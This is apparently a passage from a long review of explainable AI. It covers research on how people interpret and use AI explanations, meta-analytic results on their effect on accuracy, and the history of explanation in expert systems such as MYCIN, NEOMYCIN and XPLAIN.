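This is decent evidence that organising information around questions helps people. It is weaker evidence for the theory of illocution, because the interfaces differed in more than one way. The second added both interaction and anticipated questions, and the third added both free questions and a longer list. A designer might have predicted the same results without Achinstein's theory. The study also measured only how well the explaining went. The credit and heart-disease tools supplied the underlying accounts of each decision, and any errors in them would have reached users through all three interfaces.

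## What do people do with an explanation they are given?

The statement view includes the psychological claim that users take in the content of an explanation more or less as it stands. Observation and experiment, rather than philosophy, can settle whether this is true. The psychologists in DARPA's program thought it was mostly false and had an account of what people do instead.

### A surprise, a story and its gaps

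Suppose the cardiologist has seen the digitalis program recommend the standard dose for dozens of patients, and today it recommends half. Surprised, she asks why. She reads "because serum calcium is high" and reasons that calcium and the drug both excite the heart, so the program recommends less of the drug. But she notices that this patient's calcium is only slightly raised, which hardly seems enough to halve the dose, so she guesses that the program also allows for his weak kidneys. To test the guess, she looks up another patient with the same calcium level and healthy kidneys. If the program halved that patient's dose too, the kidneys probably had nothing to do with it, and she needs a better explanation.

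Hoffman and colleagues describe the same sequence, taken from a model by their teammate Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts think in real situations. The program supplied five words, and the cardiologist worked out the rest by self-explanation.

Where she sees a gap depends on what she already knows. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues analysed 23 cases of people trying to make sense of complex situations. In their model, a story is a chain of states, and at each link the person judges whether one state could have led to the next. They discuss a bottle that rolls off a shelf. Anyone will accept that it smashes, but that it melts makes sense only if the floor is as hot as an oven. People doubt the same link because they all know how bottles behave. Knowledge of calcium varies much more, and the patient may doubt the first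 link because he thinks of calcium as something in milk that is good for his bones.

Readers seem to make these checks routinely. In an older experiment that Klein and colleagues review, people read that Frank had a broken pipe (or a broken leg) and called the plumber. They were slower to respond positively after the broken leg version, apparently because they first had to revise what they believed about Frank.

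### Peirce on surprising facts

Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller trace this account back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his idea of abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Philosophers and computer scientists often write abduction as a short argument:

1. $D$ is a collection of observations.
2. The hypothesis $H$ would, if true, explain $D$.
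3. No other hypothesis explains $D$ as well.
4. Therefore, $H$ is probably true.

Deduction requires less knowledge from the reasoner than abduction does. Anyone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man can conclude that Socrates is mortal without knowing anything else. In abduction, the hypothesis $H$ isn't among the observations, so the reasoner has to supply both it and the competing hypotheses from her own knowledge. A cardiologist who sees a half dose thinks of calcium, kidneys and potassium, while the patient thinks that he is getting better or that the drug has stopped working.

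Hoffman and colleagues think the short argument leaves out most of what Peirce meant, and they pieced together a longer process from his writings. It begins when someone observes an event that surprises her. Her surprise depends on what she already knows, since a person with no expectations can't be surprised. She thinks of one or more possible explanations, judges how plausible they are and tentatively settles on one, which further cases may overturn. Hoffman and colleagues infer that explaining an AI system must also be exploratory. A program can give the user a hypothesis, but she has to judge and test it herself.

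That is reasonable, but Peirce was describing someone who has to find a hypothesis, whereas the user of an XAI system receives one. The line about calcium spares the cardiologist the step that Peirce considered creative. He also wrote that a hypothesis sometimes "comes to us like a flash", which Hoffman and colleagues admit complicates the matter. Experts often recognise a situation at once without weighing alternatives, and a cardiologist who has seen fifty such cases may simply sign the prescription. Tania Lombrozo, a leading psychologist of explanation, regards explanation and abduction as separate phenomena. The account has a respectable origin in Peirce's work, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

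Even the most diligent user could not carry out the whole process. Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that finding an explanation that is plausible, covers all the data and includes nothing superfluous is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. People presumably stop at the first explanation that seems good enough, so a lot depends on how well they can judge whether it is.

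### Seventy-three cases of explaining

For *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) collected 73 real cases of one person explaining something to another. They were most interested in explanations of complex systems and technologies. They built two models from the cases. One describes local explaining, which begins when a device does something surprising, and the other describes global explaining. In both models, the explainer has to consider the learner's perspective and knowledge and find out whether the learner is satisfied. The researchers also found in these cases evidence against several common beliefs about how explaining happens and what helps people learn.

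In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues also conclude from the same cases that local and global explanations are hard to separate. People who explained how a system works often brought in a particular instance, and people who explained a single event often added a generalisation. A cardiologist explaining the half dose to her patient would probably generalise too, telling him that the drug and calcium act together on anyone's heart. Hoffman and colleagues also found that recipients made a deliberate effort to make sense of whatever they had heard.

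These were archival cases, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers chose them because an explanation had taken place. They are therefore good evidence of how explaining goes when somebody wants to understand, but not of how often ordinary software users want to. Hoffman and colleagues concede that some users do not care how a system works and just want to do their work, and that self-explanation may be brief, superficial and inconsistent.

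Research in education suggests that explaining material to oneself may be worth the effort. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had students talk aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved more problems had explained more of the material to themselves and had judged more accurately what they did and didn't understand. Abler students may both explain more and solve more problems, so this result alone does not show that explaining to oneself caused the learning.

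### Feeling that one understands

People can fill the gaps in a story only if they notice them. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, is the classic evidence that they often don't. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for things like the plots of films or how to cook a dish, so it wasn't just general overconfidence.

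Psychologists have since disputed how to interpret this. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that some participants had misread the first question and rated how well they knew what a zip does. When the instructions directed people to the physical mechanism, their estimates came closer to what they could explain. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. This suggests that trying to explain something makes people more cautious about their knowledge in general, as well as showing them a specific gap in their account of the zip. Either way, a patient may sincerely say he understands the line about calcium and still be unable to say what calcium does.

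XAI researchers have found similar gaps between how much people think they understand and how much they do. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) is an experiment on four ways of explaining a machine-learning model:

- its architecture
- a picture of where the boundaries between its decisions lie
- the importance of each feature
- a counterfactual, meaning a change to the input that would have changed the output

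The researchers tested people on what each explanation stated and on what it left unspecified. With the explanations they found easier to understand, participants did well on the stated information but badly on the unspecified information. An explanation can therefore feel clear while its readers draw unwarranted conclusions from what it omits. For example, the calcium line doesn't mention kidneys, so a junior doctor might well conclude that kidneys don't matter.

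*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared what people believed they could do after an explanation with what they could do when tested. Its preliminary results cover transparent models, counterfactuals and Shapley explanations, a kind of feature attribution. People who saw Shapley explanations thought they knew enough to change an outcome, but the explanations did not significantly improve their ability to do so. Counterfactuals helped people to change an outcome but made them significantly worse at generalising to other cases, perhaps because they drew attention to the few features that someone could change. A questionnaire about clarity would not detect either effect.

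Training in data science doesn't reliably keep people from misunderstanding explanations or trusting them too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and then surveyed another 197. One of the tools was SHAP, which calculates Shapley explanations by removing different groups of features and measuring the effect. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts represented, and many trusted the tools too much. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) recounts that people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler ones and found them more mentally taxing.

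Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, take the misuse by Kaur's data scientists as a sign of how much people need to explain things to themselves. That may be too generous, because someone who glances at a chart, finds it roughly as expected and moves on has also misused it, while explaining very little to herself. The misuse is strong evidence against the assumption that users take in the content as it stands, but weaker evidence that they go through Klein's whole sequence.

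### One explanation, several readers

*The Who in XAI* (2024), by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, directly tested the interaction view by showing the same explanations to people with and without a background in AI. The explanations accompanied robots' actions. Two robots used plain language, one to give its reasons and the other only to say what it was doing. A third displayed only numbers from its calculations. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. People with a background in AI thought the numbers might help diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. Some of the others took numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence. Both groups also used the explanations in ways the researchers had not intended.

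Experts can differ just as much among themselves. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require of explanations under the European Union's data protection law. One participant said that a SHAP plot made the model understandable, while two others thought such plots might be misleading. Another wanted more text because they understood it better than plots. Participants also said that a customer who did not understand the explanation could still use it to contest a decision, since it showed where to inquire further. An explanation may therefore be useful for some purposes even when the recipient understands very little of it. But these are opinions from a small study, and nobody tested what customers would do.

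*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, reports a larger experiment at Oregon State University that tested people's understanding of an AI agent playing a simple strategy game. The 124 participants watched the agent decide which of four regions to attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. A third saw bars representing the different kinds of reward the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the choice or any explanation of it. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote how they thought the agent worked.

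Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better accounts than the group with none. The reward bars were more help than the maps in predicting the agent's choices, but every group's success rose and fell sharply from one decision to the next. Nobody's predictions showed signs of improving with practice. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no single explanation suited all the participants and situations. The results they summarise give each group's average at each decision, so they show differences between situations much more clearly than differences between participants.

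The team then tried a more complicated game with 22 students, who were all asked to assess the agent. Half saw explanations that included a tree of the futures the agent had considered. The other half watched an agent that did not model the future, and their explanations showed only its immediate options. Of the 11 students who saw the tree, 10 drew on an explanation at least once when commenting on the agent's reasoning, compared with 5 of the 11 who saw the shallower explanations. The researchers realised that participants had to work out how to use the explanations as well as make sense of them, and went on to design a guided review, one of several tools that help users explore.

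An earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), varied the explanation itself. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of how a music recommender chose songs. The explanations differed in completeness, which is how much of the system they covered, and in soundness (close to fidelity), which is how truthfully they described the parts they covered. Some were high or middling in both, and others were high in one and low in the other. Completeness improved participants' mental models more than soundness did. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and stopped trusting them.

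A shorter explanation isn't necessarily better. People who get a simplified story notice that the songs don't fit it, and then have to work harder to reconcile the two. With 17 participants, the study can suggest this mechanism but not measure it, and people who volunteer to discuss a music recommender may be more patient than a nurse on a night shift. But Hoffman and colleagues note that experts can prefer less detail, presumably because they already know the causal relationships a longer account would describe.

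### When an explanation arrives

If people look for explanations when they are surprised, explanations should matter most after something surprising happens. Lamia Alam tested a version of this idea in a 2020 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, which Mueller and colleagues summarise. People used a simulated AI system for diagnosing patients. Explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Local explanations made people more satisfied with a decision at the time, while global ones influenced how well they thought they understood the system at the end. Written rationales did not raise satisfaction, although Alam found that physicians often use them. These results all come from people's ratings, so they do not show that anyone understood the diagnosis better.

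Kizilcec found something similar in *How Much Information?* (2016). Students in an online course graded one another's work, and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got an explanation of how the grading worked. Giving them more information, including the raw grades, removed the benefit. Explanations had little effect on trust when the grade matched what the student expected, as *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes.

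The results matter for DARPA's experiments, in which one group of users received an explanation for every decision. If explanations help only at the few moments when a user is puzzled, averaging their effect over the whole session will make them look almost useless.

### The averages in 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into classes. It measures the effect of explanations in standard deviations, so that studies with different tasks can be compared.

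| Comparison | Participants | Average gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 means that the average person with advice and explanations does better than about 70% of people working alone. A gain of 0.09 puts that person ahead of about 54% of people who had the advice without the explanations, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

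Even the smaller figure may be too high. Explanations added 0.28 to the benefit of the advice in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily be chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals nothing.

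Other recent reviews reach similar conclusions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) covers user studies of saliency maps in which the AI's accuracy mattered a great deal and factors related to the explanations mattered surprisingly little. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes studies of non-experts in which explaining individual predictions improved performance no more than displaying the model's confidence. Explanations seem to have more effect on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This is partly a concern, because the data scientists Kaur studied were too trusting.

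Haag measured only accuracy, so his 0.09 does not prove that nobody understands explanations. A user may understand an explanation perfectly and still make the same choice as before. Haag also had to exclude studies in which people received explanations after a task to learn for the next one, where self-explanation should help most.

There is also some evidence of real benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), by Ziyang Guo, Jessica Hullman and Berk Ustun, reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one of them, people tried to spot deceptive texts with the help of an AI system, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Guo and colleagues also offer a reason why so many other studies find little. Let $x$ be the features of a case, $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction and $z$ the explanation. Most XAI methods compute $z$ from the other two, so $z = E(x, \hat{y})$.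 Now imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows all the relevant statistics, and let $V$ be the best average score she can achieve with the information she has. Then

$$V(x, \hat{y}, z) = V(x, \hat{y})$$

The explanation is worth nothing to her, because it contains nothing that she couldn't have worked out. If it helps real people, it does so by drawing their attention to information in $x$ that they had overlooked or misjudged. Its value therefore depends on the reader's particular shortcomings. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, adds that a disappointing result may be due to the task. If the details of each case contain little useful information, no explanation can help much, and researchers should check this before recruiting participants.

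All these averages rest on a modest number of studies, though probably not as few as one widely reported count implies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory put the share at 0.7%, or 128 papers in the published version. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but not "user study", which is probably the most common name for such a test, so they must have missed a good many. They write that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences is a better guide to prominent work, and it found that only one in five had evaluated their methods with users.

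The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with one that contained obvious errors.

### Would a model of the user help?

An average gain of 0.09 could mean that everyone benefits slightly, or that some people benefit a lot while others do worse than they would have without the explanation. Haag's figures can't show which is true. They do show that results vary less between studies than one might expect. After he removed five unusual comparisons out of 68, the share of the variation he could attribute to real differences between studies, rather than chance, fell from 50% to 15%. But two studies can have the same average even if the individuals within each differ enormously.

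The studies by Ehsan and Kaur, together with the experts' disagreement over SHAP plots, suggest that the same explanation affects people differently. None of these experiments tested a user model, so they don't show that the program needs one. A user model can help only if it represents the differences between users that matter, and researchers know rather little about which those are. A background in AI seems to matter. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own user study, suggests that personality traits may matter less than expected when people make complex decisions with an AI system.

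A program that adapts to its users would also have to do better than a good explanation that is the same for everyone, and experiments on personalised explanations try to test this. It would have to do better than simpler remedies too. Alam's results suggest showing an explanation only when the diagnosis changes, and Mueller and colleagues propose letting users ask for one. The digitalis program could do either without knowing whether its user was a cardiologist or a patient.

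## Why did expert systems that could show their reasoning fail to explain it?

Letting users ask for explanations is an old idea. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. When it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. These replies were accurate and seemed like good material for teaching medical students. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975 and decades later became one of the critics inside DARPA's program, tried to teach with them and found that they explained very little.

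### Rule 543

MYCIN had two parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base held about 450 rules, which the team had worked out with physicians over four years (Clancey, 1979, *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*). The inference engine contained no medical knowledge and applied whatever rules were in the knowledge base.

Rule 543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly the rule supports each conclusion, with 1 meaning certain.

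The engine worked backwards from what it needed to find out, a method called backward chaining:

1. It took a goal, such as identifying the organism behind the meningitis.
2. It collected every rule with a conclusion about that goal, and tried them in numerical order.
3. To see whether a rule applied, it turned each condition into a new goal and started again from step 1.
4. If the rules could not settle a condition, it asked the doctor.
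5. If all the conditions held, it recorded the conclusion and its certainty.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient, J. Smith. When MYCIN displayed a question about whether Smith was a compromised host (someone with weak defences against infection), the doctor typed WHY. The program printed a message that the answer would help determine whether Smith was immunosuppressed, followed by Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY again and got Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY produced Rule 543, with a note that its other three conditions already held.

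The doctor then answered no, which established that Smith had not received steroids, so Rule 543 failed. When the doctor later asked how the program had concluded this, it cited Rule 395 and the question that had led to it. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes WHY as moving up the chain of goals and HOW as moving down it.

MYCIN's trace was useful. A doctor who has seen patients take steroids for a few days without harm to their immune defences can see from the trace that Rule 395 is too sweeping, and can discount the advice. Few XAI methods today are as faithful to the system's reasoning, because MYCIN printed the actual rules it was using.

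But after the third WHY, a student would wonder what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Typing WHY a fourth time would not help, because MYCIN treated the word as a question about which of its rules needed this fact and what that rule was for. It could not treat WHY as a question about whether the rule was true. Randall Davis, who wrote the explanation facility, had pointed this out in 1976.

The medical answer is that steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN contained none of this. Its knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The certainty factors also hid reasons because, according to Clancey, they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. A student who read 0.4 as a probability would have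 misunderstood it, and MYCIN had no command that would have corrected the mistake.

### A wrong answer about a 34-year-old

Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules to discuss cases with students. A student played the doctor, asking for test results and proposing diagnoses, and GUIDON compared each move with what MYCIN had done on the same case. About 200 other rules determined how GUIDON taught, including when it offered a hint.

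In one session, a student suggested that a patient's meningitis might be due to *Neisseria*. When GUIDON asked for his evidence, he gave the patient's age, 34. The program replied that this was not evidence for *Neisseria*, even though the knowledge base contained a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) writes that the exchange rather surprised him and was pivotal for him.

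The immediate cause was that MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions. It therefore had no conclusion about *Neisseria*, and whatever the student offered would have been insufficient. A more serious underlying problem is easier to see in a rule about alcoholism. Under that rule, *Diplococcus* may be the cause if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks; being over 17 is not evidence for *Diplococcus*. Age is evidence in the *Neisseria* rule, but both rules list it as a condition in the same format, so GUIDON could not tell the two uses apart.

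The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to account for. In another consultation, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection caught in hospital, an inflamed throat, an ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. Alcohol and a missing spleen both bear on *Diplococcus*, but MYCIN asked three questions about other matters between them. The full and correct explanation was that MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which somebody had typed them in, though a student might well suspect some subtle diagnostic plan.

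### Blackened teeth

Another of MYCIN's rules forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. Clancey used this rule to distinguish three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN lacked. He called the chemistry and the social consideration *support*, because they justify the rule. He used *structure* for the way medical facts fall into groups. The tetracycline rule belongs with many other reasons not to give a drug, most of which concern some undesirable change in the body. He used *strategy* for the plan that leads a doctor to think of the rule at the right moment, after settling on a diagnosis and before writing a prescription.

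The physicians were not at fault for leaving these things out. MYCIN solved its cases well without them, and when Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. An experienced doctor doesn't need to go through the steps between a child's age and the choice of drug, because they are the same for every patient.

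A learner does need these reasons, partly because they make rules easier to remember and partly because they indicate when to break them. If tetracycline is the only drug that will save a four-year-old, it is worth giving even though it may discolour the child's teeth. Reasons also help with cases that no rule foresaw. *Coccidioides*, a fungus, causes a form of meningitis that Californian doctors associated with visits to the San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had not been to the valley fell ill. Someone who knows how the fungus reaches people can make sense of these cases, but a rule based on where patients have travelled gives the wrong result.

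It is also hard to know where to stop when giving the reasons for a rule. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are content once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth, because they already understand why it is undesirable. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with concepts they already have, and that the choice of steps to include depends on the learner's purpose and prior knowledge. By then, Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe were experimenting with causal explanations tailored to the user's expertise.

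Clancey also wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholics may draw secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weak. This is far better than repeating the rule, but it too relies on some self-explanation, because the reader must supply the facts that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the throat and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

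### NEOMYCIN

Starting in 1980, Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as a new program, NEOMYCIN. They began by recording a Stanford physician, Tim Beckett, as he taught. Beckett was good at describing how to think about a case without mentioning any particular disease. For example, he would tell students to ask a few general questions before narrowing their focus, or to consider serious causes as well as common ones.

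NEOMYCIN stored this kind of advice separately from its medical knowledge. The medical knowledge included a family tree of diseases, with labelled links such as "causes", "is a kind of" and "is an unusual cause of". The diagnostic procedure consisted of metarules (rules about how to use other knowledge) that contained no medical terms. One metarule was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up the unusual causes of that disease, found the group that includes *E. coli*, and investigated that group. A low white blood cell count would be relevant, but the program first asked the broader question of whether the patient was a compromised host.

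Southwick gives the example of a user who asks NEOMYCIN why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently. The program answers that it is rounding out its information by looking into the patient's medical history, which is a reason a doctor would recognise. MYCIN had asked J. Smith's doctor the same question, but its reason for asking lay in a chain of three rules, two of which existed mainly to save further questions.

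The separation took Clancey and his colleagues many hours of work with the people who had originally written the rules, to establish what each condition was for. The project concentrated on strategy and structure and left the gap in support largely open. Clancey wrote of trying to keep physicians away from the "bottomless pit" of support. NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it was asking about steroids much better than it could explain what steroids do.

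### The medicine behind the digitalis program

William Swartout's 1977 digitalis program explained itself by translating its own code into English. When a user asked how it checked a patient's calcium, it printed that if serum calcium was above 10, it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to the reasons for reduction. When asked why it wanted the calcium level, it printed that it was checking sensitivities, as a step towards beginning therapy. It could print nothing about what calcium does to the heart, and some of its output was only bookkeeping. Swartout (1981) observes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that these bookkeeping steps were more likely to confuse a physician than enlighten her.

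In spring 1979, Swartout asked medical students and junior doctors to use the program and ask aloud whatever they wanted to know, and he answered. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which the program could have answered. Some were unsure what its questions meant. One wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was steadily abnormal. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have given this answer, because the programmer had known this fact but never put it in the code. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

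His solution was to have a second program write the first one and keep a record of how it did so. He called the system XPLAIN. It started from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts about causes, such as that extra digitalis, high calcium and low potassium each make the heart more prone to fire on its own, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm. The *domain principles* held general methods of treatment. One of these concerned how to anticipate that a drug will be toxic, and contained a pattern to look for among the causes:

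$$\text{finding} \;\rightarrow\; \text{dangerous change} \;\leftarrow\; \text{more of the drug}$$

It also contained a method with blanks in it: if the finding is present, reduce the dose of the drug, and otherwise maintain it. XPLAIN built the digitalis program as follows:

1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
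2. For that goal, it selected the principle above and searched the domain model for anything that fitted the pattern.
3. It discarded unsuitable matches. The finding could not be the drug itself, the same finding could not count twice, and the combined effect of the finding and the drug had to be at least the sum of their separate effects. High calcium and low potassium passed.
4. It filled in the blanks for each, producing one piece of program that lowers the dose when calcium is high and another that lowers it when potassium is low.
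5. It went on breaking down whatever remained until it reached operations that the computer could already perform, such as multiplication, and it kept the whole tree of goals.

When a physician typed "why?" in response to a question about potassium, XPLAIN found the current step in the tree and printed the larger goal, which was to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then printed the causal facts that had matched the pattern: low potassium and digitalis both make the heart fire more readily, which may cause fibrillation. Finally, it printed the filled-in method, which was to reduce the dose if potassium is low. When the physician asked the same about calcium, the answer was shorter and drew the analogy with potassium, because the system kept track of what it had already explained.

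A programmer could have added a paragraph about calcium to the old program. But nobody would have to update that paragraph when the code changed, so it might no longer match what the program did. XPLAIN generates the code from the same facts it uses in the explanation, so the explanation is faithful as well as informative. The principle also works for other drugs if someone supplies the relevant causes.

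The method has limits. If the domain model is wrong about calcium, the program and its justification will both be wrong in the same way. XPLAIN asked the developer for any numerical weights it needed, so it could justify lowering the dose but apparently not lowering it by a quarter. It did not try to answer questions about what its terms meant, since Swartout thought this required a program that could represent how the user's understanding of a term differed from its own. The evidence that XPLAIN's explanations were better consists of its printouts set beside the old ones. The new ones are plainly better for a cardiologist. A patient who did not know what potassium does in the blood would still be lost, although a program with this domain model could in principle work out which causal steps he was missing.

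### The Explainable Expert System

Swartout's group at the University of Southern California developed XPLAIN into a general framework for building expert systems. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that programs needed the same knowledge to explain themselves as their developers needed to maintain them. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticized existing systems for mixing facts, methods and terminology in their rules, keeping no record of their own design, and being unable to take part in a dialogue.

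The group's main demonstration was an adviser for people programming in the language Lisp, which could recommend, for example, replacing the command SETQ with SETF. A conventional expert system would have stored that recommendation as a rule, without the reasons for it. This one contained the facts that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, that SETF can assign one to many other kinds of storage location, and that a replacement makes a program easier to maintain if the new command has more general uses than the old. It also had a general plan for improving any quality of a program, which was to apply the changes that enhance that quality. It derived the recommendation from the facts and the plan, and recorded the derivation. When a goal matched none of its plans, it could restate the goal in equivalent terms, for example by splitting "assess the symptoms" into a separate goal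 for each symptom, and it recorded these steps too.

Paris adds in a footnote that some readers may not believe that SETF makes programs easier to maintain. Such disagreement is one of the best arguments for the approach, because a programmer who sees the reason for a recommendation can disagree with that reason and know why, instead of just accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

The system also planned each explanation to achieve a goal, such as persuading the user to make the replacement, and kept the plan. If the user didn't understand, it could consult the plan and try another approach. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists other expert systems built with the framework, for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping physicians prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. Many of the explanation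 strategies carried over from one subject to another.

These projects support the conclusion that a knowledge base helps explanation when it holds the reasons behind the rules as well as the rules. MYCIN had a knowledge base and could reason over it in steps that anyone could list and check, but its explanations still failed students. As Southwick put it, "shallow rules give shallow explanations". To make an explanation faithful, the reasons must also be the ones that shaped the program, rather than plausible ones added later. Even a false reason can help people learn, though. Generations of medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited the idea, but Clancey thought it still worked as a mnemonic.

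### Why the work stopped

By 1991 researchers knew fairly well what an explanation facility should do, but few commercial products did it. The standard tools for building expert systems offered minor variations on WHY and HOW, which Southwick attributed partly to the tools having to work for any subject. They made no provision for collecting the knowledge that better explanations would have needed. Collecting it was slow and demanded a lot of busy experts such as physicians. Clancey had warned that it turns the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge".

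Meanwhile, companies were losing interest in expert systems, which were costly to keep up to date, and researchers were moving to methods that learn from data. Swartout's solution could not be applied to these methods. XPLAIN could record the reasons for each piece of code because something had chosen that code for a reason, but nobody chooses the individual numbers in a neural network. The only record of the network's design is its training data and training procedure, and neither contains a reason like "calcium makes the heart more excitable".

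When explanation became urgent again after 2015, much of the new work started roughly where MYCIN had. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe the systems of the 1970s and 1980s as aiming largely to put their internal goals and strategies into words. Feature attribution similarly reports what happened inside a model, or something close to it. A bar chart that gives serum calcium the largest score has the same gap as the calcium line, and unlike a rule trace, it may not be faithful to the model. It is a little surprising that the earlier research was forgotten, because DARPA had paid for some of it. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, note that the Explainable Expert System was part of the agency's Strategic Computing Initiative. Finding out what a program did was trivial with a rule-based system but is a hard research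 problem with a neural network, so it would be unfair to call all of the new work a mistake, but it was a mistake to treat that first step as the whole of explaining.

### Does background knowledge help people?

Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, tried to combine the approaches of the two periods. In their view, seeing inside a black box is useful but not enough, and a bare score or probability lacks context. They want AI systems to have access to expert knowledge with recorded sources, so that a physician could compare an unexpected recommendation with the established science on the drug. They define an explanation as "an account of the system", including the knowledge it used, that is sensitive to the user's understanding, context and current needs. This definition is close to a compromise between the statement view and the interaction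 view. But it comes from a survey of earlier systems, and the paper offers no experiment to show that people understand such accounts better.

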